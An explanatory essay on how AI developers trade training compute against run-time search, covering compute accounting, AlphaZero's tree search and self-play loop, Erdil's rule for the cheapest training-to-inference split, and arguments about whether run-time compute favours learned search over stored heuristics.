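# Trading Training Compute Against Search at Run Time

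## Stored skill and search at run time

An AI system uses computation at two stages. Training uses a large amount once and sets the numbers inside the system that hold its skill. The system then uses a much smaller amount each time it answers a question or chooses a chess move. Within limits, developers can use less computation at one stage by using more at the other. For example, a weaker program that works longer on each problem can match a stronger program that answers at once.

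Multiplication is a small example of this trade. Working out 47 × 86 by long multiplication takes ten steps, made up of four one-digit multiplications and six small additions. Someone could instead memorise the product of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. That table has 10,000 entries, and at ten steps an entry it takes 100,000 steps to prepare, after which each answer takes one step to recall. The table takes far more steps than long multiplication for a single question (100,001 against ten), but far fewer for a million questions (1.1 million against ten million). The two methods take the same number of steps at a little over 11,000 questions.

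Amortization means doing a computation once, in advance, so that many later problems take less work, and training a neural network is an example. Stored skill resembles a memorised multiplication table, while search resembles long multiplication. A table of two-digit products doesn't cover 347 × 286, and extending it to three-digit numbers makes it a hundred times larger, while long multiplication only goes from four one-digit products to nine. Long multiplication also relies on a small memorised table of one-digit products. It combines stored answers with a procedure that uses them on demand, as the strongest game-playing programs do.

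### Counting the computation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are its weights, or parameters. One run from input to output is a forward pass. Researchers count the work in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training compute is the FLOP used to produce a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used to run it. These quantities differ so much that people compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten.

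A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Each forward pass yields one token, which the model adds to its input before the next pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, give two approximate formulas. A model with *N* weights that trains on *D* tokens needs about 6*ND* FLOP of training compute, and one forward pass needs about 2*N*. (A training token costs three times as much because training also runs backward through the network to work out how to change each weight.)

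Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives rough sizes for a GPT-4-class model: a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. The formulas then give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 2 × 10¹⁵ for one answer, so training takes as much compute as 30 billion answers. Forethought leaves out the constant factors of 6 and 2 and gets ten billion. The difference hardly matters with inputs this rough, and a popular product could plausibly generate either number of answers. Forethought reports that commercial systems apparently do use more compute to answer users than to train.

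"Inference compute" is therefore ambiguous, because it can mean the compute used for one query or for all queries, and the two can change independently. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles total compute and output, as Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* illustrates, but doesn't improve any single answer. Letting the model write ten times as much before it answers uses more compute per query and may well improve the answer.

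Reasoning models depend on that second possibility. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a later version of the Forethought essay, splits language model training into pre-training, which teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and post-training, which refines the model, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to collect more reward. A chess program's reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as in *Diversifying AI* (2023). A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, brought these models to wide attention. OpenAI's announcement showed o1's score on a hard mathematics test rising with both the compute used for reinforcement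 learning and the compute used on each problem.

An advantage of run-time compute is that the user can choose which problems to use it on. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one, whereas a tenfold larger pre-training run raises the cost of every problem. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, was surprised at how readily run-time compute replaced training compute in his experiments, since a single query uses so little compute compared with a training run. His explanation was that run-time compute has to find a good answer for one case, while training has to find weights that work for every case the system might meet.

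### How tree search works

Run-time search uses computation on a particular problem to generate, compare and choose among options. Monte Carlo tree search is a standard method for board games. It represents the game as a tree, with the current position at the root and each legal move or reply leading to a new position. In Go or chess the whole tree is far too large to examine, so the program builds a small part of it, one position at a time, and returns most often to the branches that have looked good so far.

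Plain Monte Carlo tree search needs no knowledge of a game beyond its rules. When it reaches a new position, it plays random moves from there to the end of the game and records who won. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used 10,000 of these simulations per move for Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite edges of a hexagonal grid.

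DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did away with the random games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a neural network that takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate, called the value, of who will win. The search stores three numbers for each move in its tree: the network's prior probability *P*, the number of times *N* the search has tried the move, and the average value *Q* of the positions found beyond it.

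1. Starting from the current position, take the move with the highest *Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). Do the same from the position this leads to, and carry on until the path reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Run the network once on that position. Attach its move probabilities to the new branches and keep its value estimate.
3. Go back up the path, adding one to the count of every move on it and updating each average to include the new estimate.

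The term *U* keeps the search from settling on one move too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that values run from 0 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win and that *U* is exactly *P* / (1 + *N*). Move A has a prior of 0.6, nine visits and an average of 0.50, which gives it a score of 0.56. Move B has a prior of 0.3, one visit and an average of 0.45, which gives it a score of 0.60. The next simulation goes to B, although A has the higher average, because the search has barely examined B. If that simulation reaches a position valued at 0.15, B's average drops to 0.30 and its score to 0.40, and the following simulation goes to A.

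AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games, in about 0.4 seconds. It then converted the visit counts at the root into move probabilities, π, with more-visited moves getting higher probabilities. Each simulation takes roughly one forward pass, so the search uses about a thousand times as much compute per move as playing the network's first choice.

### Turning search into stored skill

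Search makes the network's move choices better, so its output can serve as training material for the same network. AlphaZero, the version of the program for chess, shogi and Go, runs this as a loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, start with random weights and no human games. The program plays against itself, with 800 simulations behind every move. For each position *s* it stores the search probabilities π and, once the game is over, the result *z*. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

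$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where **p** and *v* are the network's own move probabilities and value for that position. The first term pulls the value toward the actual result, and the middle one pulls the network's move probabilities toward those the search arrived at. The last term discourages large weights. The program uses the adjusted network in its next searches, so the next games are a little better and the network has something slightly stronger to imitate.

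*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves on the network's choices as long as the value estimates it relies on are accurate enough. A search guided by bad estimates concentrates its visits on bad moves, which the network then learns to copy. The rules of the game guard against this because they determine the correct result of every finished game, whatever the network estimated.

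The loop needs both search and a network. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes, a search finds a good move for one position but retains nothing for the next, while a network can apply what it learned to positions it has never seen.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 to adjust its weights. The chips were of different generations, so the ratio is not exact, but most of the training compute clearly went to playing games, and therefore to search. This search counts as training compute because it went into producing the model. So a large amount of training compute may include a great deal of search, whose results end up in the weights.

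Anthony and colleagues, who arrived at a similar loop independently, isolated one step of it to test how much of the search a network can absorb. They recorded the moves of the plain 10,000-simulation search in some 400,000 Hex positions and trained a network to imitate them. Choosing its moves with a single forward pass, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. With so few games, the true rate could lie between about 46 and 61 percent, so the two are best described as about equal. The network used far less computation per move, though the board was only 9 × 9 and the search judged positions by random play. In an earlier attempt on Atari video games, the network fell well short of the search it copied, even with 800,000 recorded moves.

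Part of the difference may lie in what the network copied. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on only the search's chosen move and another on the full distribution of the search's visits across moves. The two predicted the search's move about equally well, but the second was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) When two moves are nearly equally good, their visit counts are similar, which lets the network be more accurate in positions where the choice matters. AlphaZero's π is the same kind of target.

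Putting the trained network back into the search improved play again, and the combined program beat the plain search in 97 percent of games. Consulting the network halved the speed of the search, but doubling the simulations of the plain search raised its win rate only to 56 percent, so the network's benefit far outweighed the slowdown.

In Go, training can build only part of the benefit of search into the network. After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move, and at 3,055 when it played the move the network rated highest, without search. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which used search when it beat the European champion. Training had therefore given the network professional strength in a single forward pass, but search at run time still added more than 2,000 points. Forethought describes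 this end state as a plateau, where the network can no longer get meaningfully better at predicting what it would do with search.

### How much computation, and what kind

Anthony and colleagues borrow from dual-process theory in psychology, which separates fast, automatic thought (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). They liken the network to System 1, because it picks moves without looking ahead, and the tree search to System 2. The comparison suits their program, but it combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is how much compute goes to training and how much to each query, which can be measured in FLOP. The second is whether the computation searches or applies a stored heuristic, a learned shortcut from input to answer that doesn't compare options.

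A long computation need not be a search. Long multiplication takes ten times as many steps as recall but involves no comparison of options. Among the techniques for changing inference compute that Villalobos and Atkinson survey, tree search and repeated sampling change the number of forward passes, while others change the number of weights. A model with ten times the weights uses ten times as much compute per token, but the extra weights may only store more shortcuts. Even a reasoning model that writes a thousand tokens may only be working through a sum column by column.

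A short computation can still include search. Suppose a position has three candidate moves and three replies to each. A wide enough network could evaluate all nine resulting positions in parallel in its early layers, pick out the opponent's best reply to each candidate in the next few, and then choose among the candidates. That single forward pass would contain a search two moves deep. The number of layers limits how deep such a search could go, and the width limits how many branches it could hold, so a real chess position would be hard to search this way.

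For this reason, the bare AlphaGo Zero network is hard to classify. Forethought accurately describes it as playing from pure intuition, "with no explicit search", since no search code runs. But the weights may still carry out some lookahead of their own, and a rating of 3,055 is consistent with either possibility. The Hex network's even score against its teacher is ambiguous in the same way, because the network may have stored the conclusions of the search or learned a compressed way of searching.

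Engineers wrote AlphaZero's tree search by hand, and training improved the estimates it uses but could not change the procedure. In learned search, the trained network carries out the search on its own. A reasoning model can do this in its written reasoning, for example by trying one approach to a problem, dropping it and trying another. No programmer laid out those steps, and the model learned to compare approaches during training.

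## The cheapest split between training and running a model

Running a model for longer can make up for less training because, as Jones argued, search has only one problem to solve. Most of the extra compute in a larger training run goes to other problems. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ for one forward pass, a ratio of a trillion. If ten times the compute per token improved GPT-3's answers as much as ten times the training compute, the larger training run would need an extra 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP once, and the longer run time would need an extra 2.7 × 10¹² FLOP per token. Longer run time would then use less total compute up to a trillion tokens, and more training would use less beyond that.

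A developer can also mix the two. Ege Erdil concluded in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024) that the cheapest mixture should use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and for running the model.

### Deriving the rule

On a chart of training compute against inference compute per query, both in orders of magnitude, the combinations that give the same performance form a curve. Erdil assumes that this curve is a straight line, so that β orders of magnitude of extra training always replace α orders of magnitude of inference. If the number of queries stays the same, total inference compute over the model's life changes by the same factor as compute per query, so the same trade-off applies to the total.

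Let *T* be the training compute of some design and *I* its total inference compute. Moving a distance *t* along the line multiplies training by 10^(β*t*) and divides inference by 10^(α*t*), which makes the total

$$S(t) = 10^{\beta t}\,T + 10^{-\alpha t}\,I, \qquad S'(0) = \ln 10\,(\beta T - \alpha I)$$

If the slope *S*′(0) is negative, more training lowers the total, and if it is positive, less training does. At the cheapest design the slope is zero, so β*T* = α*I* and

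$$\frac{T}{T+I} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The total is a sum of two exponentials and curves upward everywhere, so it has only one such point, a minimum. Erdil's published proof moves along the line in the other direction and has a sign error in the derivative, which contains 10^(β*t*) instead of 10^(−β*t*). Both equal 1 at *t* = 0, so the error doesn't affect the result.

Erdil's first example is a laboratory that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference, with α = β = 1. With ten times the training compute, it can reach the same performance using a tenth of the inference compute, which reduces the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 (10 for each).

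In the second example, one order of magnitude of training replaces two of inference, and the laboratory has 300 zettaFLOP. Splitting this equally now uses more compute than necessary. Raising training from 150 by 0.1 orders of magnitude and cutting inference from 150 by 0.2 gives about 188.8 + 94.6, a total of 283.5. This is almost exactly the lowest total for the same performance, which is reached when training uses two-thirds of the compute. From a split of 200 and 100, the same step raises the total to 314.9, and the opposite step raises it to 317.4.

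In its essay on increasing returns, Epoch AI derives from the same trade-off that a model's output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*, where *c* is α/β. With *c* = 2, using 200 units of compute for training and 100 for running the model produces about 19 percent more output than using 150 for each. Maximising output on a fixed compute budget gives the same shares as minimising compute at fixed performance.

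In Jones's experiments with Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a 15-fold cut in compute during play. That makes β = 1 and α = log₁₀ 15, or about 1.18, so training should take 1.18/2.18, or 54 percent, of the total compute. An equal split would need only about 0.3 percent more compute for the same strength.

Only a very unusual exchange rate would move the cheapest split far from the middle:

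| Inference compute that makes up for ten times less training | α (with β = 1) | Training's share of the cheapest total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.26 times as much | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3.2 times | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 times | 1 | 50% |
| 15 times | 1.18 | 54% |
| 100 times | 2 | 67% |
| 10 billion times | 10 | 91% |

This is why Erdil expects rough parity even though nobody knows the rate precisely. Moderate departures from the optimum also add little to total compute. With α = β, using three times as much compute on one side as on the other raises the total 15 percent above the minimum. A ten-to-one split raises it 74 percent, and a hundred-to-one split makes it five times the minimum. By this argument, laboratories have a strong reason to avoid very lopsided splits but hardly any reason to aim for exact equality.

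### Curves that bend

Measured equal-performance curves look roughly like an L with a straight, sloping corner. Along the slope, training compute and run-time compute can replace each other. Toward the ends, a large increase in one saves very little of the other.

Overtraining trades training compute for inference compute by training a smaller model on more data than would minimize training compute for the same performance. Villalobos and Atkinson worked out the curve for this tradeoff from DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that predicts a language model's error from its number of weights and training tokens. In total, overtraining can cut inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude in exchange for about 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute. The first part of that saving takes almost no extra training compute, because training compute changes little with model size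 near its minimum, but the last part takes a great deal. Making the model larger than the size that minimizes training compute raises both the compute per query and the training compute needed for the same performance, because the same training compute covers less data for a larger model.

The rule can still apply when the exchange rate between training and inference compute varies, because, as Erdil notes, the rate only has to hold near the design in question, with α/β as the local slope. Total compute is then lowest where the ratio of training to inference compute equals that slope. Villalobos and Atkinson count a trade as efficient if saving one order of magnitude of one kind of compute takes fewer than six extra orders of magnitude of the other. If the point of lowest total compute lies within that range, training takes between 14 and 86 percent of the total.

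Economists measure the bend by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 for Erdil's straight line and 0 for a right-angled L. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, estimate it at about 0.76 for weights against training tokens in the Chinchilla law. To keep their model of a profit-seeking AI company simple, they set it to 0, so that extra weights without extra data add nothing. Their model therefore has no tendency to bring training and inference costs closer together. The company's chosen level of quality determines both the weights and the data, and the ratio of training to inference compute is three times the training tokens divided by the tokens sold.

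Training can also change the exchange rate. In the solvable linear model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), error falls as a power of the number of attempts at run time, and more training makes this decline steeper, up to a limit. While the decline is still getting steeper, the best policy puts more compute into training than a calculation assuming a constant exchange rate would give. After that, the constant-rate balance applies again.

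Recent language models give a rate close to the one in Hex, but it is measured in tokens rather than FLOP. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To reach 70 percent, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens, while the others needed 111,300. The paper reports this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.16 orders of magnitude. A token also takes more FLOP to generate with a larger model. Ord estimates that ten times the training compute usually goes with about three times the weights, and so three times the compute per token. If these models follow that pattern, the smaller ones needed only about 4.5 times the inference FLOP, and training's share in the split that uses the least total compute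 falls from 54 percent to about 40. The training figures for most closed models are estimates, so these results support only a share somewhere near half.

### Demand, prices and quality

Erdil's rule gives the shares of compute that go to training and to running the model, but the amounts depend on demand. When α = β, performance depends on training compute multiplied by compute per query. If the expected number of queries rises a hundredfold, the developer uses the least compute for the same performance by training with ten times as much and using a tenth as much on each query. Total compute then rises tenfold and is still split equally between training and running the model. But the developer has to choose the size of the training run before the queries arrive. If demand turns out ten times higher or lower than forecast, the developer will use 74 percent more compute than it would have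 with perfect foresight. Erdil assumes perfect foresight and acknowledges that this is false in practice.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption explicitly in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and calculate its effect. They minimise training plus inference FLOP for a given quality and number of tokens served. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens should train a 7-billion-weight model on more data, which saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 percent. By the usual formula of two FLOP per weight per token, the smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP of inference, so the extra training must take 0.7 × 10²². Training's share rises from about half to about two-thirds. The smaller model uses less compute overall only if it serves more than about 600 billion tokens.

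A FLOP may not cost the same in training as in inference. With a price on each term of the total, the same derivation gives α/(α+β) as training's share of spending. If inference FLOP cost half as much as training FLOP, a laboratory with α = β should still spend equally on both, which buys twice as much inference compute. Erdil mentions two reasons why prices might differ. Inference may be more limited by how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, which would make each FLOP more expensive. But most inference happens after training, when chips are cheaper and the money set aside for it has had time to earn a return.

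In Erdil's calculation, every user also gets the same performance. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, inference compute can differ from task to task. This alone doesn't change the split. Even if some users need a thousand times as much compute per answer as others, the derivation still holds if ten times the training compute cuts inference compute tenfold for everyone, because the total then falls tenfold too.

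When the exchange rate differs between tasks, the slope that determines the best split is the average of α/β over all tasks, weighted by how much inference compute each uses. Suppose 60 percent of inference compute goes to simple requests that the model already answers with as little compute as it can, and the rest goes to problems where α = β. More training saves no inference compute on the simple requests, so the average slope is 0.4 and training's share drops to 29 percent. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, expects rates to vary with skill as well. Extra attempts by a weak model mostly repeat its failures, and a very able model has little left to gain, so extra attempts help most at skill levels in between.

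### When the substitutes run out

Some later work treats parity as an established fact. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Erdil for its premise that a model's lifetime inference compute is generally within one order of magnitude of its training compute. But Erdil's argument is mainly about what a cost-minimising developer would do, and it applies only while there are still ways to substitute one kind of compute for the other. Erdil thinks that if the conclusion fails, the most likely reason is that those ways have run out.

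Suppose a popular model has used 1 unit of compute for training and needs 100,000 for inference. With α = β and no limit on the trade, total compute would be lowest with about 316 units for each. If known techniques can shift compute by only one order of magnitude, the best the developer can do is 10 units for training and 10,000 for inference, so inference still takes 99.9 percent of the compute. No reachable split satisfies *S*′(0) = 0, so the exchange rate no longer determines the split.

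The range over which a developer can trade training compute against inference compute depends on how many techniques they can combine. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate a range of about one order of magnitude for each technique and two or three for combinations. Overtraining and pruning, which deletes the least important weights after training, both save compute by shrinking the model, so their combined range is probably less than the sum of the two. Overtraining and tree search work in different ways, and in Hex their combined range was close to the sum. GATE also limits this range. In its worked example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given up to 100 times the usual inference compute can match one trained with 10³¹ FLOP, and any task beyond that needs a larger training run.

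The same limit applies to a lab that trains a large model to answer only a handful of research questions. The lab would need to increase its compute per question enormously for its total run-time compute to match its training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson found a useful range of about six orders of magnitude only where a program can check answers with little compute, as with code or formal proofs. They have low confidence in that figure because it extrapolates well beyond their data.

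The cheapest split for a heavily used model depends largely on how small the model can get before extra training data stops making up for the missing weights. Sardana and colleagues discuss a conjecture by De Vries that a model below about 30 percent of its Chinchilla size can't catch up, however much data it is trained on. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion weights and found no such limit. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 training tokens per weight, against the usual 20 or so. However, they tested the larger models only up to 1,000, and at these extremes each further improvement took exponentially more data. Scaling laws fitted to ordinary training runs also overestimated how much the extra data would help. Overtraining may therefore keep working well past the usual range, but with diminishing returns.

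## Why the split might affect what kind of algorithm training finds

Two systems that reach the same score with very different amounts of run-time compute may work differently. A small, overtrained model that answers at once can do little to compare options, so it probably relies on stored heuristics. A less trained model that uses thousands of forward passes on each answer has enough compute to search. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training responds to this difference and may produce a network that searches when searching improves performance.

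"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network fits it too, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. Mesa-optimization is learned search with the added condition that the network represents what it is searching for. You can't tell from a system's results alone whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for anything, because its designer did the searching.

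Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) distinguishes direct optimization, which searches for a solution at run time, from amortized optimization, which applies what a system has learned from solved examples. With unlimited compute, direct optimization would find the best solution, while amortized optimization would only match the solutions in its examples more and more accurately. A chess program that uses tree search needs the rules and a lot of compute, while an amortized player needs to see millions of games.

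*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes training and run-time search in language models in much the same terms, but treats them as independent. Hubinger and colleagues connect them, with an argument that has four premises:

1. Performing well on a task takes some minimum of optimization power, meaning that something has to rule out most of the possible behaviours. Training can do this in advance, or the trained network can do it while running.
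2. As in Jones's explanation, training has to cover every situation, while the running network only deals with the present one.
3. Run-time compute limits how much the network can rule out for itself.
4. Training arrives at whichever division of the work performs best.

If all four hold, plentiful run-time compute favours learned search and a tight limit favours stored heuristics.

### The 2019 model in numbers

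Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, one for each time a process halves the number of remaining options. Picking one option out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They imagine an environment with *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, or rule for choosing actions. Training supplies *P* bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Producing a network that can contribute *x* bits through its own search uses up *f*(*x*) of them. Training has to divide the remaining bits among all *N* situations, while the network applies its *x* bits in full to whichever situation comes up. The best amount of search is then

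$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad P - f(x) \ge 0$$

If each further bit of search ability takes more training than the last, it is best to improve the network's search until one more bit would take *N* bits of training, which is the point where *f*′(*x*) = *N*.

The paper does not specify *f*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *f*(*x*) = 100*x*² and that training supplies a million bits. The best amount of search is then *N*/200 bits, up to *x* = 100, where the training bits run out.

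| Distinct situations (*N*) | Bits per situation without search | With search, no run-time limit | With search limited to 10 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 997.5 from training + 5 from search | the same |
| 10,000 | 100 | 75 + 50 | 99 + 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 + 100 | 9.9 + 10 |

Training can prepare thoroughly for each of a thousand situations, so search adds almost nothing, but when there are a hundred thousand, the network does best by putting everything into search.

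Run-time compute enters the model only as an upper limit on *x*, in a footnote of the paper. If a network searches by trying options at random, each extra bit doubles the number it has to try, so 10 more bits take about a thousand times the compute. A network with good heuristics for what to try first needs much less compute.

Training compute, by contrast, doesn't change the best amount of search as long as some training bits are left over, because the condition *f*′(*x*) = *N* doesn't involve *P*. With 10,000 situations, doubling *P* leaves the best amount of search at 50 bits and raises the contribution of stored heuristics from 75 bits to 175, so the share of search falls from 40 percent to 22. In this model, then, a developer who moves compute from training to run time changes the algorithm mainly by raising the limit on search.

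Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its assumptions favor search. Real situations share features, so one heuristic can serve many of them, which is why they call *N* vague. The model also assumes that the difficulty of building a search barely depends on the environment, because search is a general procedure. But efficient search draws on knowledge of the particular problem. For example, finding values that satisfy a list of logical conditions is hard in general but easy when each condition has at most two terms, if the algorithm exploits that fact. The bits from search and from heuristics may also not sum, since a search can use its effort ruling out moves that the heuristics would have avoided anyway.

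Training may also fail to reach a searching network at all. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that each improve performance a little. A search has to generate options, evaluate them and choose among them, and one of these parts may be useless without the others. Suppose the first bit of search requires an extra 500,000 training bits. With 10,000 situations, the best searching network then gets 75 bits per situation, against 100 for pure heuristics, so search is no longer the better option. With 100,000 situations, it gets about 71 against 10, so search is still much better, but only if training can get past the stage where a half-built search brings no benefit.

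Training also can't favour search for its own sake because, as Redwood Research argues, it selects internal patterns through the behaviour they produce. Judged by behaviour, a heuristic that gives the same answers as a search on every training problem is just as good.

The case for search is strongest where heuristics often fail. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, but Go and chess have so many possible lines of play that the best programs of 2019 searched on every move. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to generalize better in such environments because it can adapt to a new situation immediately. Training can correct a heuristic only after the network has failed in that situation.

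### Limits on running time

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to push training toward precomputed heuristics. A preference for networks with short descriptions would push it toward search, since a search procedure can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour it produces. Storing the routes through a thousand mazes, each with 500 two-way junctions, takes up to 500,000 bits, but one path-finding procedure works for all of them.

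Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) objects that this comparison ignores limits on compute. Developers fix a network's compute before they train it. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search inside such a network would use compute that a better set of heuristics could have used, and Vendrov doubts that gradient descent prefers short descriptions strongly enough to make up for that. He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as solving random mazes.

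One commenter replied that search needn't mean going through a long list of candidates. People solving hard problems evaluate few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov would not call that very search-like, so part of the disagreement is about the word. The point about compute holds under either definition, but it depends on the budget being small. As the selection argument predicts, it applies most strongly to a network that answers in one pass and less to one that runs for thousands of passes.

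Pressure for speed affects a model through developers' decisions, such as using fewer layers, capping the length of the reasoning, penalising long answers or distilling a slow model into a fast one. These decisions reduce the maximum amount of search the model can do. The pressure doesn't act on the weights directly, because a forward pass takes the same compute whatever the weights are, and ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finishing its computation in the early layers.

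The resources needed to check an option matter as well as the number of steps available. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes selection, which generates options and evaluates them, from control, which steers along a single path using feedback. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are controllers. If evaluating an option takes almost no resources, a system can check them all and take the best. As evaluation takes more resources, the system has to choose more carefully what to evaluate, and at the extreme it commits to one path without comparing anything. A chess program does both, since it has one chance to play each game well but runs a search to choose each move.

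Besides stored heuristics and search, training might find a control algorithm. A network with many run-time steps could use them to take an action, observe the result and correct itself, without comparing options.

### Where the search sits

AlphaZero's search is hand-written code. Silver and colleagues report that in its match against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute for each move and evaluated 80,000 positions a second. That is nearly 5 million positions a move, about 6,000 times the 800 simulations behind each move in training. The extra search required no change to the weights. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second but lost, because AlphaZero's network directed its search to far more promising lines.

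Hubinger and colleagues expect hand-written search to make learned search less likely, since the system already has what the network would otherwise need to learn. AlphaZero's network only has to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it may do both using only heuristics. But training also rewards the network for predicting the outcome of an 800-simulation search, and a network that looked a move or two ahead would probably predict it better. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a network trained to play chess well without tree search would plausibly have to learn something like it.

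In a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, any search is implemented by the weights. Hubinger and colleagues consider recurrent networks, which carry intermediate results from one step to the next, more likely to learn search. Millidge similarly argues that a powerful search is hard to build in a fixed-length pass without recurrence or branching. A loop removes the limit on length, but the branches of the search still have to fit in the network's working memory.

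However, a network that repeats a computation isn't necessarily searching. It can solve a maze by blocking off every dead-end square except the start and finish, then every square that has now become a dead end, and so on. In a maze without loops, only the route from start to finish remains. Run for long enough, this procedure works on mazes of any size without comparing routes. A looped network could learn it as a simple local rule, even though mazes are the standard example of a task that rewards search.

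A reasoning model can search in its written text. With Vendrov's figure of 50 serial steps per forward pass, a thousand reasoning tokens allow up to 50,000 serial steps, as long as the tokens carry the intermediate results forward. Before reasoning models existed, Millidge counted prompts that ask a model to reason step by step as a very basic form of planning.

The weights determine when the model drops one approach and how it judges another, and reinforcement learning shapes both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-R1 as trained on rewards for outcomes, with no tree search, and marks the use of tree search in OpenAI's o1 and o3 as unknown. If DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contains search, training on outcomes was enough to produce it.

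Language models can also use run-time compute in ways other than writing this kind of text. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers generating several complete answers and exploring a structured space of intermediate steps. When engineers write the code that scores and chooses among these, that code does the search, much as in AlphaZero. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the related point that run-time computation involves a policy for using tokens as well as a number of tokens, and that training changes which policies are worth using. A model trained to check its own work may gain a lot from longer reasoning, while a model trained to answer at once may gain more from a vote among several attempts.

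The kind of algorithm a distilled model learns depends on what it was trained to copy. A model trained on a slower model's written reasoning can still search in text. One trained only on final answers has to fit any search into the few forward passes that produce its answer, and otherwise it stores the conclusions of another system's searches. AlphaZero's network is a distilled model of the second kind.

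### Objections and replies

Extra steps may only apply more heuristics one after another, as in a long sum, and much of the text that reasoning models write may be like this. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) offer some evidence in *Are More Tokens Rational?* that not all of it is. They wrote 3,000 puzzles in which a model sees the values of 3 to 16 on/off variables over several trials and has to find the pair that determines the outcome under a logical rule. They balanced the frequencies of 0s and 1s so that no statistical shortcut would reveal the pair.

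DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 mostly tested pairs of variables one at a time when there were few variables. With more variables, they shifted toward going through the trials and eliminating pairs that didn't fit. Both methods count as search in written text because they compare options. The reasoning models stayed nearly perfect as the puzzles grew, while models that had to answer immediately soon fell to chance or below. Qwen3 also kept testing pairs under rules such as "exactly one of the two is on", where a single trial tends to rule out fewer pairs.

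One limit of these results is that another language model sorted the answers by method, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 examples. Hu and colleagues also found that the length of the reasoning grew only in proportion to the number of variables, even though the number of pairs rose from 3 to 120. The models probably skipped many pairs, either by ruling them out in groups or by guessing well which to test first, so learned heuristics seem to have guided the search. The puzzles also left no shortcuts, so they show that reasoning models can search when they have to, but a heuristic may be enough on ordinary questions.

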